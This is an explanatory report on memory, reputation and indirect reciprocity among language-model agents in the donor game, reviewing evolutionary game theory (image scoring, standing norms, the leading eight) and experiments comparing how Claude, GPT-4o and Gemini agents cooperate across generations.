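# Memory, reputation and indirect reciprocity among language-model agents

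## The donor game and what memory means for a language-model agent

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which one individual helps another because of how that other treated someone else, or because they expect someone else to return the help later. Biologists and economists have long studied it in people. Researchers now also study it in agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such an agent consists of a language model and the instructions, goals and stored information that a surrounding program gives it.

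*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reproduces the text of one encounter between two language-model agents. An agent named 2_4 holds 74 units of a resource. It meets a stranger named 1_3, which holds 56 units and which, under the experiment's rules, it should never meet again. Agent 2_4 must decide how many units to give up, and 1_3 will receive twice that number. The prompt also describes three earlier gifts, none of them to 2_4. In round 3, 1_3 gave 60% of its resources to 1_2. In round 2, 1_2 gave 50% to 1_10, and in round 1, 1_10 gave 50% to 1_11. The prompt then repeats 2_4's own strategy, which is to begin with a moderate donation and then give more to the generous and less to the untrustworthy. By that strategy 1_3 has earned a fairly large gift, but the strategy contains no figures, so the model has to choose the amount.

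### The game and its payoffs

The encounter is one round of the donor game, which some authors call the donation game. One agent is the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can cooperate, which costs it an amount c and gives the recipient a benefit b, or it can defect, which means giving nothing. The benefit is larger than the cost, and both are above zero (b > c > 0). Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, set the cost at 1 and the benefit at 5:

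| Donor's choice | Donor's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −c = −1 | b = 5 | b − c = 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a single encounter, the donor does better by refusing. It loses one unit if it helps and nothing if it refuses, and the recipient cannot respond to either choice.

A population of refusers is nevertheless worse off than a population of helpers. Suppose agents alternate between the two roles. If everyone helps, each agent gives up 1 in one turn and receives 5 in the next, an average gain of 2 per turn. If everyone refuses, each gains nothing. But a lone refuser among helpers does best, averaging 2.5 per turn, because it receives the 5 and never gives up the 1.

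Playing many rounds does not remove this difficulty by itself. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a game in which no pair meets twice and only the two parties see what the donor did. Because later partners will not know what the donor chose, its choice does not affect its future payoffs, and refusing avoids the cost of helping. This is true in every round, so self-interested agents always refuse. Helping can be in the donor's interest only if later partners learn how it acted. Even then, whether helping is worthwhile depends on the cost, the benefit and how much the donor values later rounds.

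In the version that Vallinder and Hughes use, donors choose how much to give rather than simply whether to give. The recipient gets double, so a gift of x units has a cost of x and a benefit of 2x. Each agent starts with 10 units, and the average holding after twelve rounds would be 10 if nobody gave anything and 30,720 if every donor gave everything it had. The simulation model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) keeps the yes-or-no choice but adds mistakes, in which a donor that intends to help occasionally fails to do so. A refusal on an agent's record is therefore not sure evidence of its intentions.

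### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping someone because they have helped you or can repay you. It needs repeated meetings, so experiments on indirect reciprocity try to rule it out by never pairing the same two agents twice. Zhu and colleagues have nine agents play 36 rounds, the number of different pairs that nine agents can form. Vallinder and Hughes state the same rule, but it cannot hold strictly in their game, where twelve agents play twelve rounds and each has only eleven possible partners. This probably matters little, because the prompt does not list the agent's own past dealings, and an agent that cannot tell whether it has met a partner before would struggle to repay it.

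Indirect reciprocity takes two forms. In the downstream form, A helps B, and C later helps A because of it. Agent 2_4 would be acting as C if it rewarded 1_3 for the gift to 1_2. In the upstream form, commonly called paying it forward, A helps B, and B then helps C. A downstream helper needs to know something about its partner's past, while an upstream helper only needs to know what it has received. Vallinder and Hughes cite an earlier study by Leng and Yuan that found both forms in OpenAI's GPT-4.

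This difference affects what an experiment can detect. The prompt for agent 2_4 includes its present resources but not what any earlier donor gave it, so the agent has almost no information about past help to act on. Zhu and colleagues' agents keep a history of their own encounters, including what they received. If one of them helps a stranger after receiving help, it may be responding to the stranger's reputation or to the help it received, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone.

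In downstream reciprocity, a record also serves two purposes. It informs the donor about the recipient, and it gives the donor a reason to care how its own choice will look to whoever reads about it next. An agent could respond to only one of these. For example, it might reward generous partners without realising that its own refusals will count against it.

### Why a language model needs stored text

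Unlike a human player, who remembers at least some of the game, a language model retains nothing between calls (requests for a response). Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, hold a great deal of general knowledge, but using the model does not change them. Each response therefore starts afresh from the text in the request. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how coding assistants resend the instructions, tool descriptions and whole message history on every call.

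Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for its commercial Claude models. The interface developers use to reach the models is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation with each request. A trial feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, but each stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Developers can also write the earlier replies attributed to Claude themselves. A model therefore has no memory of its own against which to check the past that a prompt presents. This is why agent 2_4's strategy has to be quoted in full in its prompt, even though the prompt introduces it with "As you will recall".

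Giving an agent memory thus mostly means storing text and putting it back into the prompt at the right moment. The text is usually stored in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and makes the calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the straightforward solution, and also describes systems in which the model itself decides what to save and look up. A drawback of these systems is that the model may not have been trained to do this well.

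Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, distinguish memory stored outside a model, as text or in a database, from memory held in its internal states or written into its weights. Outside storage is usually easier to inspect and correct, but how well it works depends heavily on what is stored and retrieved. The donor-game experiments use outside storage, so their agents learn about one another through text and their weights don't change.

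Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare such storage to a shopping list, which replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it on paper, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, agent 2_4 only has to read and judge three sentences instead of remembering what 1_3 did. The comparison also suggests two possible sources of error, since a list may omit something and a reader may misjudge what is on it.

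### Four forms of stored text

Experimenters have given agents this kind of text in four main forms. Vallinder and Hughes use two, the trace and the inherited strategy. Zhu and colleagues built their ALIGN system around a third, a public message log. The fourth is private notes. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest example, RepuNet, which is designed for groups of agents that choose whom to deal with.

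| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The experimenter's program | The donor in that round | One decision |
| Public message log | The recipient, after each choice by a donor | Every agent | The whole game |
| Private notes and scores | The agent that keeps them | That agent only | The whole run, though new scores supersede old ones |
| Inherited strategy | Agents that did well in the previous generation | New agents, when they form their own strategy | As long as newcomers keep adapting it |

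Agent 2_4 read the trace, which contains three facts, only one of them about 1_3. The agents swap roles every round, so 1_3, the recipient in round 4, was a donor in round 3. Its recipient then, 1_2, had been a donor in round 2, and the program follows this chain back for at most three steps. The first step gives first-order information, which is what an agent did. The next step adds second-order information, which includes what kind of partner the agent did it to. Here 1_3 gave generously to an agent that had just given away half its resources. The program copies the trace from the actual moves, so the trace cannot contain false information, and no agent decides what goes into it.

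With a public log, the agents themselves report what happened. In ALIGN's donation game, only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a message of fewer than 150 words, which stays in the log for all later donors to read. The message includes the recipient's judgement of the donor as well as an account of what the donor did. The rules don't require the recipient to be truthful, and some messages in the experiments were false.

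Agents that keep private notes have no common version of events. Each agent in RepuNet keeps its own database, where an entry records the agent being judged, the setting, that agent's role, an opinion in words and a score from −1 to 1. The agent revises an entry after a new encounter or a piece of gossip, and only the latest value counts. Two agents can hold opposite opinions of a third. Each individual in the model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* also has its own view of every other, but that view is only good or bad, and all bystanders see each donation.

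Private notes also make it harder to tell direct reciprocity from indirect reciprocity. Ren and colleagues let their agents meet the same partners again, in games other than the donor game. Their notes can therefore support direct reciprocity when they come from an agent's own dealings with a partner, as well as indirect reciprocity when they come from gossip. When both are combined into a single score, it is unclear from the score which led the agent to cooperate. ALIGN's agents also keep private notes, which contain past encounters and reflections on how to do better, but their partners are always new.

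Unlike the rest, the inherited strategy contains no account of any particular agent's conduct. A generation is a round of play after which the poorer half of the agents drop out. At the end of each one, the program puts the survivors' strategies and final scores in the newcomers' prompts and asks each newcomer to modify the advice into a strategy of its own. The newcomers inherit a rule for treating partners, including how to read their traces. Although a trace disappears after one decision, the rule can shape behaviour several generations later.

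### Two questions for the evidence

The experiments combine these forms more often than they isolate them. Agent 2_4 had a trace and a strategy in the same prompt, and ALIGN's agents have a public log and private notes. This makes it harder to tell how much cooperation the record produces. Zhu and colleagues ran the donation game on eight models with and without gossip, telling the agents that play would continue indefinitely. Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models refused to help every time. With gossip, the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents chose to help, ranged from 60% to 100%.

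A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't be attributed to the log's contents alone. In the gossip condition, the prompt also includes a warning that the recipient will publish a message about the donor's choice, so the comparison combines the effect of seeing the log with the effect of expecting to be reported on. Some cooperation also occurs without a record, since GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, helped in 36% of its decisions with no gossip.

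The second question is why models that receive the same kind of record behave differently. Under the same gossip rules, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always helped, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 60% of the time. Vallinder and Hughes, who used traces and inherited strategies, found that cooperation rose over the generations among agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are older models, and newer ones from the same companies may behave differently. Vallinder and Hughes also note that a change in the prompt's wording may affect one model's cooperation differently from another's, and they did not try a wide range of prompts.

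## When a record of past conduct makes helping worthwhile

Long before anyone gave language models records of past conduct, biologists worked out when such records give a donor enough reason to help. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a donor game in which the same two players almost never meet again. Each player follows a fixed rule rather than reasoning, and leaves offspring in proportion to its payoffs, so a rule spreads if its followers earn more than average.

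### Image scoring

The record in these simulations is a single number, the image score. Every player starts at 0, gains a point each time it helps and loses a point each time it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Each player also has a threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Nowak and Sigmund started 100 players with random thresholds, set b at 1 and c at 0.1, and gave each player an average of 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, so it helped newcomers and refused anyone who had refused more often than helped.

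Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players that looked only at their own scores when deciding whether to help. Cooperation stayed below 0.1%, because players ignored the recipient's score and so a high score brought no reward. When players considered both their own score and the recipient's, they helped in 55% to 80% of encounters, depending on the exact rule and how much they knew about one another.

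Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values to find out how widely players must know each other's scores. A player is good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors never help. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability q, and a discriminator that doesn't know it assumes the recipient is good.

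Consider a donor surrounded by discriminators. By refusing, it saves c. The next time it is a recipient, the donor it meets will know about the refusal with probability q, and will then withhold b. The refusal therefore costs qb on average, and helping is the better choice if

qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

With a cost of 1, donors must know the recipient's score more than one time in five if the benefit is 5, and more than half the time if it is 2. The game must also last long enough for a reputation to be useful, averaging more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds per generation, where b is the benefit, c is the cost and q is the probability that a donor knows the score. For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is 1.5 rounds if donors always know the score and 9 rounds if they know it a quarter of the time.

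Group size matters for the same reason. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen players watched each encounter, and the rest learned nothing about it. Cooperative rules made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although players in all three had the same number of encounters on average.

Nowak and Sigmund show that wherever indirect reciprocity works at all, discriminators that give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt outcompete more suspicious ones. A suspicious discriminator gains a little by refusing to help a stranger, but it gets a bad score from the start.

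### Free riders who help everyone

Even where qb is greater than c, cooperation based on image scores does not last, because of second-order free riders, who help everyone and leave it to others to refuse defectors. In a population without defectors, these unconditional helpers earn as much as discriminators, because both always help and always receive help. Selection favours neither, so discriminators can become rare by chance. When mutation later produces a few defectors, too few discriminators are left to refuse them.

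Nowak and Sigmund calculate how the share of discriminators determines whether defectors can take over in a game with two rounds per generation. If discriminators make up more than 2c/b of the population, the defectors die out at once. If they make up less than c/(b − c), the defectors take over. When helping has a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 5, these limits are 40% and 25%. Between the two limits, the defectors spread at first, mostly at the expense of the unconditional helpers. The discriminators then drive out the defectors and end up more numerous than before. Frequent small invasions can therefore protect cooperation by stopping the share of discriminators from drifting too low. In long simulations with mutation, the population cycled from discriminators to unconditional helpers to defectors and back. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the unconditional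 helpers.

Image scoring also puts discriminators at a disadvantage. A discriminator that refuses to help a defector loses a point, just as it would for refusing a generous player, and may then miss out on help itself. An unconditional helper loses c by helping the defector but keeps its good score.

Mistakes make this worse. Suppose A means to help but fails. B sees A's bad score and refuses to help A, as a discriminator should, which gives B a bad score too. C then refuses B, and so on until everyone refuses everyone. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) calls this the scoring dilemma and describes a bad image as contagious.

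### Justified refusal and the leading eight

The remedy is to stop counting a refusal against a donor when the recipient deserved it. Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule in 1986: players keep their good standing if they refuse someone who has lost theirs. Applying it requires second-order information. Later theorists found that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable when players make errors, whereas Sugden's standing rule can be, according to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020). A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few who act differently earn less.

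*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) compares the four assessment rules that appear most often in the literature. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each rule.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
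| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The rules differ only when the recipient is bad. A donor that refuses to help a known defector keeps a good reputation under simple standing and stern judging, but gets a bad one under image scoring and shunning. Under simple standing, a donor that helps a bad recipient loses c and gains nothing over refusing. Under stern judging, it loses its good reputation as well as c. So as long as occasional mistakes keep producing bad recipients, unconditional helpers earn less than discriminators under both of these rules and cannot spread by chance alone.

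In papers from 2004 and 2006, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule that can sustain cooperation through reputation. They let a donor's new reputation depend on its action, its previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. These produce eight situations, each with two possible judgements, so there are 256 possible assessment rules. A rule for acting sets whether the donor helps in each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation, so there are 16 of these. Of the 4,096 ways to pair an assessment rule with an action rule, eight kept cooperation both high and evolutionarily stable despite errors. These became known as the leading eight.

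Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe four principles that the leading eight share:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

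These principles leave three cases open: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient and a bad donor that refuses one. The donor can be rated good or bad in each case, which yields the eight rules. They include simple standing and stern judging, which Sasaki and colleagues note are the only two that ignore the donor's own previous reputation. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because they treat justified refusal as bad. If errors are very rare, all eight rules are stable whenever b is greater than c.

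People may not judge this way. Glynatsi and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether people accept justified refusal, and Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which many participants seemed to look only at what the donor did. Language models may judge differently from people.

### What self-interested agents would do

The players in these models follow inherited rules, but an agent that reasons about its own interest might look for an exception, such as refusing to help when the game is about to end. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This must hold at every point in the game, including points the agents would never reach if they all kept to their strategies. Threats must therefore be credible, meaning that carrying them out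 would still be in an agent's interest when the time came.

Their four propositions concern a donor game in which agents alternate between the two roles and no pair meets twice:

| Length of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Everyone | Universal refusal only |
| Endless | Only the donor and recipient | Universal refusal only |
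| Endless | Everyone, from a complete public record | Universal refusal, and also cooperation if γ ≥ c/b |
| Endless | Everyone, from a message by the recipient | Universal refusal, and also cooperation if γ ≥ c/b |

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in the current one.

Self-interested donors who reason correctly won't cooperate if they know which round is last, even when everyone can see everything. In the last round, a good record can no longer benefit the donor, so it refuses. The donor in the round before knows that the next one will refuse regardless, so it has no reason to help either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Zhu and colleagues class Vallinder and Hughes's experiment as a game with a known last round, which would mean that self-interest and correct reasoning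 cannot explain the cooperation in it. Nowak and Sigmund found stable cooperation with exactly two rounds per generation, but their model includes only three rules (always help, never help and discriminate). It doesn't include a rule of helping until the last round and then refusing.

The proof that agents always refuse when only the pair sees the donor's choice assumes that later partners respond only to public information. It doesn't cover agents that respond to being refused by refusing their own next partners. Among such agents, a refusal might eventually lead another agent to refuse the one that started the chain.

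### The threshold for the discount factor

With a complete public record, cooperation can rest on a drastic strategy known as the grim trigger. Every agent helps as long as nobody has ever refused, and after a single refusal all agents refuse forever. Consider a donor that has to choose while the record is still clean. If it helps, it pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. With discounting, this stream is worth

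−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each pair of rounds contributes γb − c, and each pair counts for γ² as much as the pair before it. For γ below 1, the sum is

(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and 0 later, because nobody ever helps it again and it never helps anyone. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb − c ≥ 0, that is, when γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is 0.5:

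| Discount factor γ | Value of helping forever | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.21 | 0 |

With b = 5, the threshold falls to 0.2. The condition resembles Nowak and Sigmund's because in both, the donor gives up c now to keep a future benefit b. That benefit counts for less either because the next donor may not know about a refusal to help or because the benefit comes later.

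Gossip yields the same threshold, but the proof depends on recipients reporting truthfully. Zhu and colleagues argue that a recipient has no reason to lie, because its message about the donor does not affect its own payoff. That makes honesty compatible with equilibrium, but it also means that the recipient earns no more by telling the truth than by lying.

The punishment in this proof can also give donors a reason not to carry it out. Under the gossip strategy, agents refuse only those reported for refusing, rather than everyone. A donor that refuses such an agent, as the strategy requires, will be truthfully reported as a refuser and get no more help. If γ is above the threshold, it would do better to help the offender and keep its own record clean. This is the scoring dilemma again. It does not arise while everyone cooperates, but it makes the threat less credible. Interpreting the messages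 much as simple standing does, with no penalty for refusing an agent that already has a bad report, would remove the donor's conflict.

### Why cooperation may never start

Universal refusal remains an equilibrium however informative the record is and however patient the agents are. If all the others refuse whatever the record contains, an agent that helps loses c and gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that cooperation also collapses if all recipients send untruthful messages. Glynatsi and colleagues show that always refusing is also evolutionarily stable under any assessment rule, because a good reputation is worthless where nobody rewards it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for games with larger groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. The theory thus establishes that cooperation is possible under certain conditions, but doesn't predict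 that agents will cooperate when those conditions hold.

In the evolutionary models, the outcome depends on where a population starts. Sasaki and colleagues calculate the share of discriminators needed to displace defectors. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2, a 5% chance that intended help fails and a 5% chance that an observer assigns the wrong reputation, discriminators must make up at least 58% of the population under any of the four rules in the earlier table. The share drops to about 6% under a rule that Sasaki and colleagues call staying, which leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. Image scoring and shunning do badly in a population of defectors because discriminators become bad by refusing to help them. Simple standing and stern judging do badly there because defectors become good by refusing one another, and then collect help from the discriminators.

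The behavior of agents that can reason therefore depends a lot on what they expect of each other. Two groups with the same payoffs and records could settle into opposite patterns, both consistent with self-interest. The theory does not cover the expectations a language model gets from its training and prompt.

### Errors and disagreement

So far, all agents have agreed about who is good. While they do, errors raise the benefit needed for cooperation without making it impossible. Under simple standing or stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues show, a good reputation is worth exactly b. An agent is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as donor, and on that occasion it receives b if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Errors weaken the link between helping and being good. If x is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, y the chance that intended help fails and z the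 chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, cooperation is stable when

(1 − 2x)(1 − y)(1 − z)b > c.

With all three at 10%, the benefit b must be more than 1.54 times the cost c, so cooperation would survive with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

Disagreement between judges does more damage. In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016) trace how it spreads under stern judging. Judge 1 considers A good, but judge 2 considers A bad. B consults judge 1 and helps A. Judge 1 then rates B good for helping a good recipient, while judge 2 rates B bad for helping a bad one. The judges now disagree about B as well, and B's next encounters can spread the disagreement to others.

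The table implies that under stern judging the disagreement spreads whether B helps A or refuses. Under simple standing it spreads only if B refuses, since both judges approve of helping anyone. Image scoring avoids the problem because it doesn't use the recipient's reputation, but it fails for the reasons given above. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's simulations, cooperation became established more easily under stern judging than under a more lenient rule equivalent to simple standing, but it settled at a lower level.

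*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) calculates what happens when every agent judges for itself. Under stern judging, even rare errors eventually leave each agent with a good opinion of only half the others. Under simple standing, the paper's formula gives 81% good opinions when agents misjudge 5% of the time. But if b is twice c and agents misjudge more than about 15% of the time, those that misjudge even more often earn more than the rest, so careless judgement can spread and the rule breaks down. Some of the leading eight do even worse. Le and Baek's earlier *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) cites work on a rule called judging, under which a population splits into hostile groups and cooperates less than under any of the other seven.

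Researchers have not settled how far cooperation can survive private judgement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) calls this a major open problem in the field. In the simulations that *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reviews, the leading eight norms could not maintain cooperation against a mixture of unconditional helpers and defectors. Le and Baek, citing later studies, describe simple standing as resistant to errors and mutants, at least while errors are rare.

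Kessinger and colleagues model cases between these extremes by dividing a population into groups. Members of a group share the same opinion of everyone, but different groups may disagree. Cooperation falls quickly as the number of groups grows, even if every group uses the same rule, but it falls less if agents interact mainly within their own group. Rapid gossip or a central body that announces reputations can restore agreement.

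In these models, reputations are public when everyone holds the same judgement of each agent. A public log gives agents that read text the same messages to judge from, but it does not ensure that they reach the same judgement. Two agents that apply different rules to the same message, or give different weight to an old refusal, can disagree as much as if each had kept private notes.

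## Strategies inherited across generations in the donor game

In the theory, it is always possible that every agent refuses to donate, so only an experiment can show whether agents that reason will start to cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes ran an early such experiment with language models in 2024. They gave their agents no rule for judging partners, so the agents had to develop any rule themselves.

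### How a run works

A run has twelve agents, all using the same base model. Each agent first reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. The agents then play twelve rounds in random pairs, swapping roles after each round. The six donors in each round read the trace before deciding how much to give.

An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage, because it never has to pass any of that gift on. Vallinder and Hughes therefore play the game twice in each generation, resetting the holdings and traces in between, so that every agent receives in the last round of one game. They average each agent's two scores, keep the six agents with the highest averages and add six newcomers. Ten generations involve 1,440 decisions about gifts and 66 strategies, 54 of which newcomers adapt from the survivors' advice.

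Vallinder and Hughes argue that this setup meets the three conditions for evolution. Strategies vary because the model's choice of words is partly random, newcomers learn from survivors, and richer agents are more likely to survive. The agents' instructions tell them to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will go on to the next generation.

### From gifts to holdings

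Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average holding after the last round. Recipients get twice what donors give up, so a gift of one unit adds one unit to the total. A larger average therefore means agents gave more, but the relation is far from proportional.

Suppose every donor gives everything it has. After the first round, six agents hold 30 units and six hold nothing, an average of 15. The six with 30 units are the next donors, and when they give everything away, their recipients hold 60. The average doubles every round, so after n rounds it is

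15 · 2^(n−1),

which comes to 30,720 after twelve rounds.

Now suppose every donor gives a fixed share f of its holding. Let D be the current donor's holding and R the recipient's. After the gift, the recipient holds R + 2fD and becomes the next donor, while the old donor keeps (1 − f)D and becomes the next recipient:

D′ = R + 2fD

R′ = (1 − f)D

Starting with 10 units each and repeating this twelve times gives the following averages:

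| Share given in every round | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 6% | 14 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 45% | 259 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the share donated from 45% to 50% increases the average holding by about half. A population that gives 75% ends up with almost nine times as much as one that gives 50%. The measure magnifies small differences in generosity because every extra unit given early can multiply in later rounds.

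It also gives generous runs a lot of weight when several runs are averaged. If agents gave 45% in one run and 75% in another, the two runs would average 1,871 units, while a population that always gave 60% would end with 931.

### What the three models did

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only Claude's average holdings increased over the generations. Gemini's showed no lasting trend, and GPT-4o's started low and declined.

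The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers, gives final holdings of about 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4o. By the formula above, a population would reach Claude's range by giving 73% to 79% in every round, and Gemini's by giving 40% to 50%. GPT-4o's five runs fit on a scale that ends at 40 units, which corresponds to giving about 20%. Claude's agents may therefore have ended up with ten times as many units as Gemini's while giving less than twice the share.

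This ranking applies to models from 2024. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four newer models it tested.

The results also varied between runs of the same model. Three of the five Claude runs developed high cooperation and two did not. First-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the three cooperative runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need a minimum level of initial generosity to escape mutual refusal. This would fit the evolutionary models, in which the outcome depends on how many discriminators a population starts with.

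However, five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. Even if initial giving had no influence, the two runs that failed would be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes ran Claude ten more times with the same settings, which could help test the idea, but they plotted only the holdings for those runs.

Gemini's runs also varied, and holdings in some rose for several generations and then collapsed. GPT-4o was the most consistent, with holdings declining in all five runs.

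Vallinder and Hughes then multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. In theory, cooperation should be harder to sustain at 1.5, which raises the ratio c/b from 1/2 to 2/3, and easier at 3, which lowers it to 1/3. At both settings, as before, Claude's cooperation rose over the generations, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's fell. Claude's cooperation also rose, though less, when donors saw only one earlier gift. Within this range, the choice of model affected the trend more than the payoffs did.

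In the interview, Vallinder also describes a run with a mixed population. It began with four agents on each model, and every later generation added six newcomers, two per model. Holdings were only slightly higher than with GPT-4o alone, and they declined a little over time. Vallinder's explanation is that the GPT-4o agents profited from the others' generosity at first, and the others then adjusted their strategies and gave less.

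### The strategies agents wrote

The strategies are in plain English, so a reader can work out what would happen if a whole population followed one. The examples that Vallinder and Hughes print may not be typical of their populations, but they show how cooperation could grow or fail to start.

One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with 40% and then give the average of the gifts in the trace, within limits of 10% and 70%. If every agent did this, they would all give 40% in every round.

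A tenth-generation Claude agent gave 62% in the first round. In later rounds, it averaged the gifts in the trace, weighting the recipient's last gift at 76%, the gift before it in the chain at 19% and the one before that at 5%. It then added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89%. For recipients that had given less than 24%, it used a separate formula and gave between 25% and 47%. It also adjusted its gifts slightly at random and increased them slowly over the rounds.

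Agent 1_3, from the encounter at the start of this report, had given 60%, and the two earlier gifts in its trace were both 50%. The weighted average is 57.6%, so under the tenth-generation strategy agent 2_4 would give 76.6%, or about 57 of its 74 units. Under the first-generation strategy, it would give about 39.

The added 19 points make generosity grow. If every agent followed the later strategy, gifts would reach the 89% limit by the fourth round. An agent that always refused would still receive something, but much less than the others.

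The strategy is easier to exploit by giving a little less than everyone else. Once all the others give 89%, an agent can cut its own gifts to 64% and still receive 89% from its next donor, because

0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89.

In a population that follows this strategy, an agent that is somewhat less generous than the rest would earn more, so survival of the richest should favour such agents.

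This Claude agent's strategy also doesn't allow for justified refusal, although Vallinder and Hughes chose the three-step trace because it holds just enough information for agents to excuse a donor that refuses a bad partner. A recipient that gave 30% gets 13 points more if its partner had given 80% than if the partner had given 10%. The strategy thus penalizes an agent more for giving little to an ungenerous partner than to a generous one, the reverse of what simple standing or stern judging would recommend. If the recipient gave less than 24%, its partner's conduct makes no difference.

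One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to give 20% in the first round, then 10 percentage points more to recipients that had given over half and 10 points less to those that had given under half, but never below 10%. If all agents followed this strategy, they would cut their gifts after the first round, because everyone's opening gift of 20% is under half.

By the tenth generation, one GPT-4o agent opened with 6% and raised its gift only if a donor in the trace had given over 50%. A population of such agents would stay at 6% and finish with about 14 units each. Another agent also opened with 6% but planned to give nothing if the gifts in the trace averaged less than 25%. Two agents with this strategy would refuse each other after their opening gifts, because 6% is below that threshold.

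Gemini's strategies contained no percentages. A first-generation agent planned to give "a moderate amount" and adjust it to the recipient's behaviour. By the tenth generation, the wording also included forgiveness and a smaller weight for the earlier partner's gift. The model had to convert these words into a number of units in every round, so two agents with the same strategy could give quite different amounts.

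### Selection or biased rewriting

Claude's growing generosity could come from natural selection, with generous agents prospering and passing on their strategies, or from the way newcomers revise the strategies they inherit. Newcomers are prompted to modify the survivors' strategies, so they don't copy them exactly. If a model tends to make the strategies more generous each time, cooperation can rise even when generous agents are no likelier to survive.

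Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, separates the two effects with the Price equation, which divides the change in any trait between generations into two parts:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the trait, such as the share an agent gives, and w is the number of learners the agent influences, with an average of w̄. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait influence more learners. The second is the average difference between learners and those they learned from, weighted by influence. This term is usually close to zero in genetics, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations have no preferred direction, but it often isn't in culture, because people forget, simplify and improve what they learn.

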